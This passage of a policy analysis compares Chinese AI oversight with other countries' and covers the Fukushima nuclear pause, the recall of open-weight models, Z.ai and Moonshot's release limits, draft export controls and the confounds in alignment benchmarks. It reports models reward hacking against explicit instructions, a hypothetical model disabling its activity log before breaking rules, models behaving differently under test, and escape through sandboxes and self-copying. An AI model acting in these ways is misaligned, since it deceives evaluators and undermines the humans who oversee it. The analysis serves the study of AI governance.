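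This is far more than China requires of companies that train language models, and it shows that Chinese regulators can write a binding test of how an AI system behaves. The drafters of the planned standard for AI agents could copy its structure. Its benchmark, a competent and attentive human, would be hard to copy because nobody has defined what such a person would do in place of an agent with thousands of copies. Some AI models have also behaved differently in tests than in other settings, which there is no reason to expect of a car.

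Enforcement has continued into late 2026. An online guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), lists a one-year campaign, begun in August, to inspect whether carmakers have tested automated driving functions adequately and kept complete logs. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges that they could order companies to hand over driving data. A draft traffic law would also require tests of whether self-driving cars obey traffic rules. The guide was compiled with the help of language models and advises readers to check the official texts.

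### The pause in nuclear approvals after Fukushima

The nuclear case is the only one of the four in which Beijing acted even though no Chinese product had caused harm. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Five days later China's State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered a thorough inspection of existing facilities, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). The suspension included projects that had begun preliminary work, according to International Business Times' *China suspends nuclear program in wake of Japan crisis*.

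The decision interrupted a rapid expansion of nuclear power. China had been on course to reach its 2020 capacity target five years early, according to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*.

Inspectors reported no major violations at plants in operation or under construction. This gave the State Council a reason to resume, but on 8 February 2012 it approved neither the inspection report nor the new safety plan, and asked for changes, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry One Year After Fukushima*. The next day, American regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia. Germany was more cautious than China, shutting its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident and passing a law in the summer of 2011 to close the rest.

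China resumed approving nuclear plants in October 2012, after a 19-month pause. Officials had earlier spoken of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied for plants. The government would now allow only a small number by 2015, all on the coast (Lan, 2012, *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*). It also restricted new projects to Generation III reactors, a newer type with better protection against a meltdown (World Nuclear News, *China's emerging nuclear power policy*).

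Much of this lasted. A Nuclear Safety Law took effect in 2018, and the government kept inland projects on hold for more than a decade. Approvals eventually recovered to about ten reactors a year in the early 2020s.

### Would an AI accident abroad lead to a Chinese pause?

After Fukushima, Chinese leaders treated a foreign accident as a warning about their own industry and accepted a long delay. A Chinese pause after a foreign AI disaster is therefore more plausible than Beijing's rejection of Amodei's proposal might suggest. But an AI pause would be much harder to enforce than the nuclear one. The State Council approved each nuclear plant, state companies built them, and nobody could hide a reactor. Dozens of AI developers train models in data centres, and they don't need a licence for the training itself.

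The nuclear pause also did China little harm. Nuclear power supplied about 2 percent of the country's electricity in 2011, and coal could fill the gap. Building reactors later gave no rival a strategic advantage. If Chinese AI developers stopped for 19 months and American ones did not, a Chinese lag of seven months would grow to about 26. Leaders who see AI as central to national power would find that hard to accept, unless the accident also led Washington to halt AI development.

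Regulators in 2012 also knew what to require, namely a newer type of reactor and coastal sites. Nobody can yet name a type of AI model that is reliably free of misalignment, so an AI pause would have no obvious condition for ending it, and a government might be reluctant to start one.

Beijing responded to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 with warnings and voluntary guidance rather than a pause. But the break-in was a small test, since it killed nobody and frightened few people outside the industry. After Fukushima, by contrast, Chinese shoppers emptied stores of salt because they wrongly believed it would protect them from radiation. An AI accident with many deaths would put far more pressure on the leadership than the break-in did.

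The state would most likely respond to such an accident by pausing registration of new public AI services, because the CAC already controls registration. In 2011 the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants but left existing ones running. A similar pause on AI would leave current models in use. Companies could also keep training stronger ones unless the State Council went beyond the registration rules.

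### When acting after the harm is too late

In the other three cases, the state took strong action after harm that the public could see. This fits Angela Huyue Zhang's prediction that China would regulate AI loosely until something really bad happened. Many governments improve safety this way, and it works tolerably well for trains and cars. A crash ends within seconds and leaves wreckage for investigators to examine, so the country can then spend 21 months preparing a better standard.

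An AI system that had escaped human control might not allow that much time. Even after a failure that people could contain, a slow standard might come too late. Developers release several generations of models in 21 months, so regulators could be writing tests for a model that nobody uses any more.

The threat of punishment can still help before anything goes wrong, because managers who remember the Wenzhou train crash have a reason to ask whether their equipment is safe. But studies of Chinese officials suggest that it also gives them a reason to hide failures. AI failures are easier to hide than train crashes, since a model that deceives its testers leaves no wreckage and outsiders may never learn of it. He Jiankui's experiment was almost as easy to hide, and it became public when it did because he registered the trial and journalists found the documents.

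Chinese rules may also be making failures harder for outsiders to find, even though they require companies to keep better records. Crash findings are rarely public in China. Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash* describes an exception, in which the magazine Caixin obtained official findings on a second Xiaomi crash, in Chengdu in October 2025. The door handles failed and trapped the driver in a burning car. The industry ministry has since required mechanical door releases from 2027. The authorities have allegedly censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). In the United States, companies have had to report certain crashes involving driver assistance since 2021, and the regulator publishes the data.

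In June 2026 the CAC issued rules requiring anyone who publishes tests of a product's functions or performance online to commission an officially licensed laboratory and keep records of the test. A month later Xiaomi announced that a court had sentenced a video blogger to 20 months in prison over a 2024 crash test of one of its cars, according to National Business Daily's *爆款“小米汽车碰撞测评”视频博主一审判了* (2026). Xiaomi said the blogger had deliberately fabricated his claims. Fake safety tests can do serious damage, but the June rules also burden honest testers. If the CAC applied them to chatbots and agents, independent researchers in China could no longer publish faults they found by testing a model themselves.

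When the state acts late, its priorities are part of the reason. The CAC proposed rules for generative AI within five months of ChatGPT's release, without waiting for a disaster, because it already feared the political content chatbots might produce.

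## State support for open-weight releases, and the problem of recall

Xiaomi could repair nearly 117,000 cars with one software update because the cars were still connected to the company. A developer can likewise update an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but not the copies that others have downloaded. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for download, with the government's encouragement.

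### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are ordinary computer files, and the developer loses control of them in stages.

1. The developer uploads the files to a public site, and anyone can copy them. The copies work without contacting the developer. If the developer later deletes the page, anyone with a copy can upload it somewhere else.
2. Some users retrain their copies. A bank might teach the model about its own products, while somebody else trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, several developers released altered versions within days, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.
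3. Users run their copies on their own machines. The developer can't see what they ask or what the model does, so it can't spot a fault, suspend a user or even count the copies.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British government's testing institute.

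The largest models are a little easier to recall. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A model as large as Kimi K3 therefore probably runs in a fairly small number of data centres, and persuading the biggest of them to stop running it would end much of its use, although smaller models built from it could be running anywhere.

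### A fault found a month after release

Suppose a developer releases a model for use in agents, and a month later its engineers discover that the model sometimes switches off an activity log before breaking a rule. Their options depend on how the model was released.

| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how often it has happened | Search the service's own records | Ask users, most of whom the developer can't identify |
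| Stop further harm | Switch off the agent functions, or the whole model, within hours | Delete the download page, which leaves existing copies running |
| Warn users | Write to every account holder | Publish a notice |
| Repair the fault | Retrain the model and replace it for everyone at once | Publish a corrected version, which each user has to install |
| Check models built on it | Look through the developer's own servers | Search public sites, which will miss private copies |
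| Call on the state | The CAC can order the service to stop | The CAC can order Chinese hosts to stop, but not foreign ones |

If 10,000 organisations have downloaded the model and 90 percent of them replace it within a month, 1,000 are still running the faulty version in August. That may be tolerable for a fault that spoils some work, but not for a model that can break into other systems, because one copy may be enough to cause a disaster. Even with a hosted model, a recall cannot undo the damage from June or reach an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere.

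Something similar happened with GLM-5.3, although the fault was milder. The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported the results two months after the release. In one set of tests, Irregular expressly forbade the model to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking and warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the behavior. Z.ai can train its next model differently, but every copy people downloaded in August will keep the fault.

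### What outsiders can find in open weights

The same case supports the main argument for open release, that outsiders can look for faults the developer missed or kept quiet about. Irregular could test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai running the model for it. Casademunt and colleagues recovered hidden facts from Qwen models by retraining them, and Frank measured what happened inside several Chinese models. Neither study would have been possible through a chat window. AISI also acknowledges that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights.

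Outside testing of open-weight models is worth more in China than in countries where other checks are stronger. Chinese developers publish few details of their safety tests, CAICT withholds the names of models that do badly, and employees who speak up take a considerable risk. Provincial officials cannot stop a laboratory abroad from publishing what it finds in a model it has downloaded.

Finding a fault does not repair it, and many faults would show up without the weights. Irregular's test of whether GLM-5.3 followed instructions depended mainly on reading the model's output, which a hosted service also provides. A staged release could keep most of the benefit if the developer gave the weights to independent testers for several months before publishing them. For today's models, open weights probably do more to expose misalignment than to spread its harm, but that will change once a single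 misaligned copy can do serious damage by itself.

### Why the state and the firms favour openness

The official phrase "open source and openness" dates from the 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. Xi Jinping used it at the World AI Conference in July 2026, when he said that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. According to Webster, Beijing gains from open models because they showed that China was closer to the frontier than many people had thought, they earn goodwill abroad, and they undercut the expensive services of the American companies that benefit from chip controls.

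The firms also have their own reasons to release open weights. ChinaTalk calls openness the "secret sauce" of Chinese AI because it has won the firms trust and users worldwide, though it has cost them revenue. For a start-up, a successful open release attracts investors and engineers. It also helps a firm with too few chips to both train its next model and serve customers, because others can do some of the serving. Alibaba hopes that people who use Qwen will also rent its cloud servers.

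Alibaba's recent decisions suggest that these motives matter more than official encouragement. Earlier in 2026 it offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, most likely for business reasons, according to Webster. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its best models, and it now asks outside companies that host them for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does. Chinese developers would probably keep publishing weights even if Beijing stopped praising them for it.

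The party-state therefore contributes to this risk mainly by allowing the releases, which Webster notes it certainly has the power to stop. Officials must have either judged the risk of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable or never examined the question closely.

### What Xi's July speech settled

Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Some observers instead took Xi's line about open source as a decision to keep Chinese models open whatever the danger. Xi presented four views on AI. Openness came first, but the second was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

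He expects officials to restrict open releases only if they see a risk that outweighs the benefits and that they can't reduce in other ways. He doubts that dissidents' use of open models would lead to restrictions, because surveillance and identity checks make it hard for anyone in China to reach a large audience unnoticed. He thinks a more likely cause would be a cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen.

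Another reason for the lack of urgency, Chinese experts have told Webster, is that American models are about six months ahead, so if advanced AI turns out to be uncontrollable, the Americans will probably discover this first and China can still change course. This is a reasonable strategy for dangers that depend only on how capable a model is. It works less well for faults that come from a Chinese developer's own training, as the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining did. It also assumes that American companies will notice their failures in time and publish them, and that Beijing will react. The Hugging Face break-in in July was a warning of this kind, but Moonshot and Z.ai still published Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the following weeks.

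### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai changed how it released GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it assessed the risks and strengthened the safeguards. It gave a few partners access first. Z.ai also planned a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

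The reason was the model's skill at hacking. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding software flaws than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. It was worse at turning those flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on one test against 78 percent for Mythos 5, but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored only 24.4 percent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and had not intended so large an improvement in exploiting them. This is another sign that developers can't fully predict what their training will produce, although the unexpected result here was a skill rather than a goal.

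Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. He took this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. He also compared Z.ai's plan to Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders, except that Z.ai regards openness as an advantage.

Z.ai published the weights on schedule, after about two weeks, with a licence that requires some large companies hosting the model to pass a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The review gives Z.ai some influence over the companies that serve the most users. A clause requiring them to replace a faulty version on request would be the closest an open-weight developer could come to a recall. It would not cover people who run the model privately, and Z.ai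 acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how they changed or used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The two-week delay therefore achieved little. In September CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models at hacking, so defenders with access to those models already had roughly four months to prepare, and the delay added about an eighth to that time. The published weights also kept much of the dangerous skill. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for any open-weight model. Z.ai did not say that it had used the two weeks to look for deception or rule-breaking, and Irregular's later finding suggests that any such search was incomplete.

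### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

Moonshot chose a more durable method in late October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81 percent on the company's own test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these limits. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the restricted model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

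The advantage of leaving material out of a model's training data is that the effect stays in the weights. A user can quickly train a model to stop refusing, but needs data and computing power to teach it something it never learned. This method works better against misuse than against misalignment. Moonshot can leave out material about computer hacking, but reward hacking arises from how a developer scores a model's work, so there is no set of documents to remove.

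Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. That frontier depends on what other developers have released, so as closed American models improve, Moonshot can publish stronger models and still meet this aim.

### The draft export controls of 16 October

Z.ai and Moonshot set these limits themselves. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the commerce ministry's catalogue of controlled exports, which would give the state a formal say. The proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

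A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture or training methods of a model that meets any of three conditions.

- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Developers could avoid the rule by stopping just short of the limit.
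- It ranks among the top ten in the world in performance, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or some other respect. The ministries don't say whose rankings count.

GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose release caused the most alarm in 2026, has only about 750 billion parameters. If it weren't already public, the frontier-model rule would probably cover it only because of its rankings, although a separate rule on tools for finding software flaws might also apply. One of the rankings is for safety, so a model could need a licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world. That makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in China, but not if it is to keep dangerous models from spreading.

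ChinaTalk divides the rules into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, with agents and detectors of AI-generated content somewhere in between. The table applies that division to the main items and adds misuse. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists those items in full.

| Technology | Proposed rule | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
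| AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from defences | Ban | Misuse |
| Agents for defence, core government systems and critical infrastructure | Ban | State security |
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive official category | Ban | State security |
| AI that helps to find flaws in software | Licence | Misuse |
| Weights and methods of frontier models | Licence | National advantage |
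| Chip designs and technology for very large computing clusters | Licence | National advantage |
| Translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages | Licence | State security |

### Automatic licences and interim registration

The ministries propose an automatic licence for open-source releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson said companies could basically export as soon as they had filed a report, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Colville notes that no procedure for automatic technology licences exists yet, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but points out that the licence would let them delay or block particular releases later. China used slow licensing of rare earths as leverage in 2025.

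The draft rules exempt technology that is already public. This is a poor way to make releases safer, because it gives developers a reason to rush to publish before the rules become final. ChinaTalk expects some developers to do so. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, by 4 November, eleven days before the public comment period ended, though it may have chosen that date for other reasons.

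The licensing rules for foreign customers are also odd from a safety point of view. A Chinese developer needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign company's servers, but gets a licence automatically if it releases the same model to the whole world. Use through an app or online service needs no licence, which is sensible because the developer can still monitor the model and withdraw it.

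Only the interim registration has taken effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell any of the listed technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or come under foreign control. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

The controls were apparently still a draft in early December. Akin wrote on 20 November that the range of technologies and activities was unsettled. On 3 December, more than two weeks after the comment period closed, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

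### Misalignment, misuse or national advantage

The commerce ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and its spokesperson offered to work with other countries on the risk of *shikong*. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say the aim is to stop core technologies from leaving the country. Their explanation fits the whole package better, because the announcement also covers 12 solar technologies, which have nothing to do with human control of AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes a consultant, Ryan Etzcorn, who sees a pattern of targeting industries where China holds a growing edge.

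Export controls are a weak tool against misalignment because they apply only when technology leaves the country, and a model can deceive its developer just as easily inside China. The ministries do not propose to test models for deception before release or to require a way to withdraw them afterwards.

The draft's ban on certain hacking technologies comes closer. According to Colville, it covers systems with high success rates at escaping sandboxes and copying themselves, two abilities that matter a great deal for loss of control. The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer presumably could not publish such a model. If the ban survives in the final text, it would be the first Chinese rule to keep a model closed because of abilities like these, and officials would have to measure them. Tests of what a model can do when asked would still not show what it does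 unasked, which is what makes a misaligned model dangerous.

The specialists disagree about what is driving these changes. Wagner credits the developers, who he thinks are learning to release open models responsibly. Webster expects the leadership to act when a danger to China becomes large enough. ChinaTalk emphasises the technology's commercial value. The evidence from 2026 supports Wagner on misuse, since both companies limited their models before any rule required it, though the limits were modest. ChinaTalk's explanation best fits the details of the draft frontier-model rules. Webster wrote before the draft appeared, but automatic licences are about what one would expect from a government that still wants both openness and control.

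If Beijing later used the licences to keep China's strongest models closed, a misaligned model would spread less widely and its developer could withdraw it. But foreign researchers would lose their best means of examining Chinese models, and news of a fault would again depend on companies and officials with reasons to withhold it.

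## What a comparison of China with other countries can show

Researchers can run the same tests on Chinese, American and European models whose weights are published. Chinese developers differ from American ones in their chips, funding and business model as well as in party-state oversight, and any of these differences could explain a gap in safety scores.

### What a natural experiment requires

In a natural experiment, an event outside the laboratory changes one thing for some cases and leaves similar cases alone. The cases must be alike at the start and differ in only one relevant way afterwards, and what happens to one must not affect the others. The study of Chinese air monitors came close to meeting these conditions because it compared readings from the same city just before and just after the instrument changed.

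China and the United States meet none of these conditions. American developers were already ahead when China wrote its first rules on generative AI, and oversight is only one of many differences between the two groups. The two countries also constantly influence each other. Singer and Sheehan describe how ChatGPT and the American chip controls of October 2022 helped to push Beijing towards looser regulation. The controls seemed at first to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, although their early effect was modest because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips. In Washington, opponents of a slowdown cite China as a reason not to slow down.

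In the race model, such influence distorts a comparison. In the earlier example, a believable Chinese safety floor raises the Chinese developer's safety from 0.5 to 0.8 and leads its American rival to move from 0.5 to 0.69. Someone who compared the two afterwards would conclude that the floor had raised Chinese safety by 0.11, when it had actually raised it by 0.30.

### Chips and the follower's position

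A confound is a difference, other than the one being studied, that could explain the outcome. China's chip shortage is a confound that biases the comparison in both directions. A firm with few chips trains weaker models and runs fewer copies of them, so it has fewer chances to cause a disaster, which makes Chinese oversight look better than it is. But the firm also has less computing power to spare for safety tests, which makes oversight look worse. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from other developers. Safety tests at such firms compete for computing power with experiments that would make the models stronger.

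Chinese developers trail American ones by six to eight months, so they are seldom the first to train a system with a new dangerous ability. American developers meet the dangers first, so China's record stays cleaner even if nobody there has shown restraint. The break-in at Hugging Face by American AI agents is therefore very weak evidence in favour of Chinese oversight.

Developers that lag behind do worse in tests of their models' behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, acceptance of human control, and scheming. In one scenario, a user whose business loses $90 on every customer wants help polishing a pitch to investors. If the model keeps objecting, the user boasts of having raised $2 million before. An AI judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or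 more is a pass.

Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between general alignment scores and capability in 19 models, so differences in capability would account for about half of the variation in alignment scores. A less capable Chinese model would probably score lower on alignment than an American one even if oversight in the two countries were identical.

Researchers can't simply subtract this effect, because oversight changes with China's position. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong, new rules will tend to arrive just after Chinese models have improved. Researchers who compared models before and after such a rule could wrongly attribute the improvement to the rule.

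### Copying from American models

Some Chinese models may have learned part of their behaviour from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million more exchanges.

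Alibaba has denied wrongdoing, and nobody has independently verified the allegations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*. In Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold China back. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the allegations to argue for chip controls.

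Even if the allegations are true, the copying may have mattered less than one would expect from the numbers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in one training stage of Olmo 3, an American open model. Still, the article does not treat this as crucial, and it calls DeepSeek's share negligible. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that copying helps but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that developers could not afford to use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning.

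Copying could make Chinese models less safe or safer. Anthropic says that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, Chinese models would look worse for a reason unrelated to the party-state. But a model that trains on Claude's answers might also pick up some of Claude's honesty. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek used Claude to write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which would mean that an American model helped a Chinese developer comply with Chinese censorship.

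The dates provide weak evidence that copying made little difference to the scores. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign began on 22 April 2026, about two months after Petrova and Burden published their results, so it can't have affected the four Qwen models they tested. The largest of the four still did about as well as the models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, though the three smaller ones did worse. However, Alibaba could have copied earlier without Anthropic noticing.

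Copying is also connected to the chip shortage. Interconnects points out that a company that can't buy enough chips can use someone else's by paying for answers from an American model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* instead attributes copying to independent start-ups lacking the data a company like Alibaba gets from its other businesses. The later allegation against Alibaba, which involves more exchanges than the other three together, fits this explanation poorly.

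### Size, openness and the people who grade

China's start-ups earn far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can afford fewer people to test models or write up the results. This makes Chinese oversight look worse, especially in an index that grades published documents. Age is less of a confound, since Z.ai, founded in 2019, is older than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's selection of companies may add to the problem, because its Chinese and European entries may be further from the frontier than most of the American ones. The institute includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek in the 2026 index even though the company had no model near the top of the rankings at the time of selection.

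Open weights shift the comparison in the same direction. In Petrova and Burden's test, closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and open ones 3.41, and the nine lowest-scoring models were all open. All the Chinese models they tested were open. Whether to adjust for this depends on why Chinese developers publish their weights. If the party-state made them publish, the lower scores would be part of the effect of oversight. Alibaba's policy changes suggest that the reasons are mainly commercial, so it is fairer to compare Chinese models with other open ones.

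The language of a test can reverse how models rank. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports how often models refused the same set of questions in several languages. In English, Google's Gemma 3 refused 15 percent and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 refused 9 percent. In Chinese, Gemma refused 10 percent and Qwen 12 percent. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but they are a reason to distrust a comparison in only one language. Petrova and Burden's scenarios are all in English and, as they acknowledge, reflect mostly Western norms, which probably puts Chinese models at some disadvantage.

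Their judge was also an American model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models came first and second. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having models from OpenAI and Google score about 450 of the same conversations. After they adjusted for how harsh each judge was, Claude's preference for its own family was only 0.01 points. But all three judges were American, and Petrova and Burden did not check for bias against Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute tried to reduce such bias among its human graders by explaining Chinese regulation to them, which may have led them to credit Chinese companies for obeying the law.

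### A more active American state

The comparison also assumes that the American state leaves AI developers alone, which became less true in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

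According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the US government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which the US used export controls this way. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) reports that the order ended on 30 June, less than three weeks after it began. The government has also set out a position on copying in a memo, which Fudan University (2026) interprets as an attempt to keep access to AI aligned with American interests.

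These measures concerned misuse and foreign access rather than misalignment, much like China's draft export controls. Still, the US government stopped a leading model within days of its public release, and no Chinese regulator is known to have done the same over a comparable danger. Chinese developers are also mostly private companies with shareholders, so the comparison is not simply between a state-run industry and a free market.

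As the two states come to treat developers more similarly, comparing them will tend to understate the effect of state control, whether good or bad. This matters less for the scores discussed here, because Petrova and Burden published in February and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, nine days before the order.

### How the answer changes with the comparison group

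One way to deal with confounds is to choose a comparison group that shares them. Petrova and Burden's results allow a rough comparison of this kind. The best models they tested from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba passed 66.6, 65.9 and 65.6 percent of the scenarios, an average of 66 percent. The table subtracts the average of four other groups from that figure. If the groups differed only in oversight, the result would be the effect of oversight.

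| Comparison group | Models | Average pass rate | Apparent effect of Chinese oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed American models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4.1 | 79% | −13 points |
| Older closed American models | Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | −3 points |
| Open American models | GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | +4 points |
| A European follower | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 49% | +17 points |

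The first row shows the usual comparison, which adjusts for none of the confounds. The second row compares Chinese models with American ones from an earlier generation, which roughly matches them on capability instead of date, and most of the gap disappears. Matching models by their scores on a capability index would be better, since the three older American models probably differ in ability and their pass rates range from 62 to 80 percent.

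In the third row, where every model has open weights, the Chinese models did slightly better. This is mostly because Meta's Llama did badly; OpenAI's open model scored 67 percent, about the same as the Chinese models.

Mistral resembles a Chinese start-up in that it trails the American leaders and publishes many of its models, but those models may be unusually weak on safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that a Mistral model answered more than half of a set of unsafe questions, the worst result of the four models tested. Mistral is also subject to European law, so it can't show what happens without regulation. If xAI replaces Mistral as the follower, the apparent effect falls from +17 points to about −1.

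The Future of Life Institute's index shows a similar pattern. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, which is 1.58 below the average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 0.25 below the average of Meta and xAI, and 0.41 above Mistral's score. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which work under the same Chinese rules, also differ by 0.41.

These figures suggest that the large gap in the first row is mainly between Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and all the other developers on the other. They don't support a claim that Chinese oversight makes models far more or far less misaligned than similar models elsewhere. They can't rule out an effect of five or ten points, because the Chinese average depends on only three companies and no comparison group has more than four. Even a single model's figure has a margin of error of about three points either way from the choice of 904 scenarios.

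The scores may also miss the most worrying behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. More capable models are probably better at this, which would inflate the scores of the leading American models most.

### The same firm over time, and different owners in China

Comparing a company with itself over time removes many confounds, because its country, owners and habits stay much the same. The index allows one weak test of this kind. China issued its rule on ethics committees for AI research in April 2026, between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. If the rule had quickly made companies more careful, Chinese companies should have gained on foreign ones. Instead, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell and Alibaba's stayed the same. Among the five American companies,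 OpenAI's and xAI's grades fell, Meta's rose, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change.

So the index shows no sign that the rule helped, but it could easily have missed a benefit. Companies had less than two months to respond before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and a company's internal ethics committee may not be visible to the public. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition, which makes the two editions harder to compare.

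The registration rules of August 2023 would be a better case to study, because they have been in force for years and many early Chinese models can still be downloaded. Researchers could run today's misalignment tests on models that the same company released before and after the rules took effect. They would have to account for how quickly models became more capable over that period, perhaps by also testing foreign open models released in the same months.

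Comparing China's state institutes with its private companies would hold the country constant and change the owner. Judged by published work, the institutes look better. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests for deception and self-replication, while many companies withhold the details of their own tests. This fits the view that commercial pressure discourages safety work. But testing is part of an institute's job, and an institute has no product launch to protect. Both kinds of developer also work under the same party-state, so comparing them could show the effect of ownership but not of oversight. Neither Petrova and Burden nor the Future of Life Institute included a developer owned by the Chinese state, so their scores can't show whether such developers build better-behaved models.

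### A better test, and the data it needs

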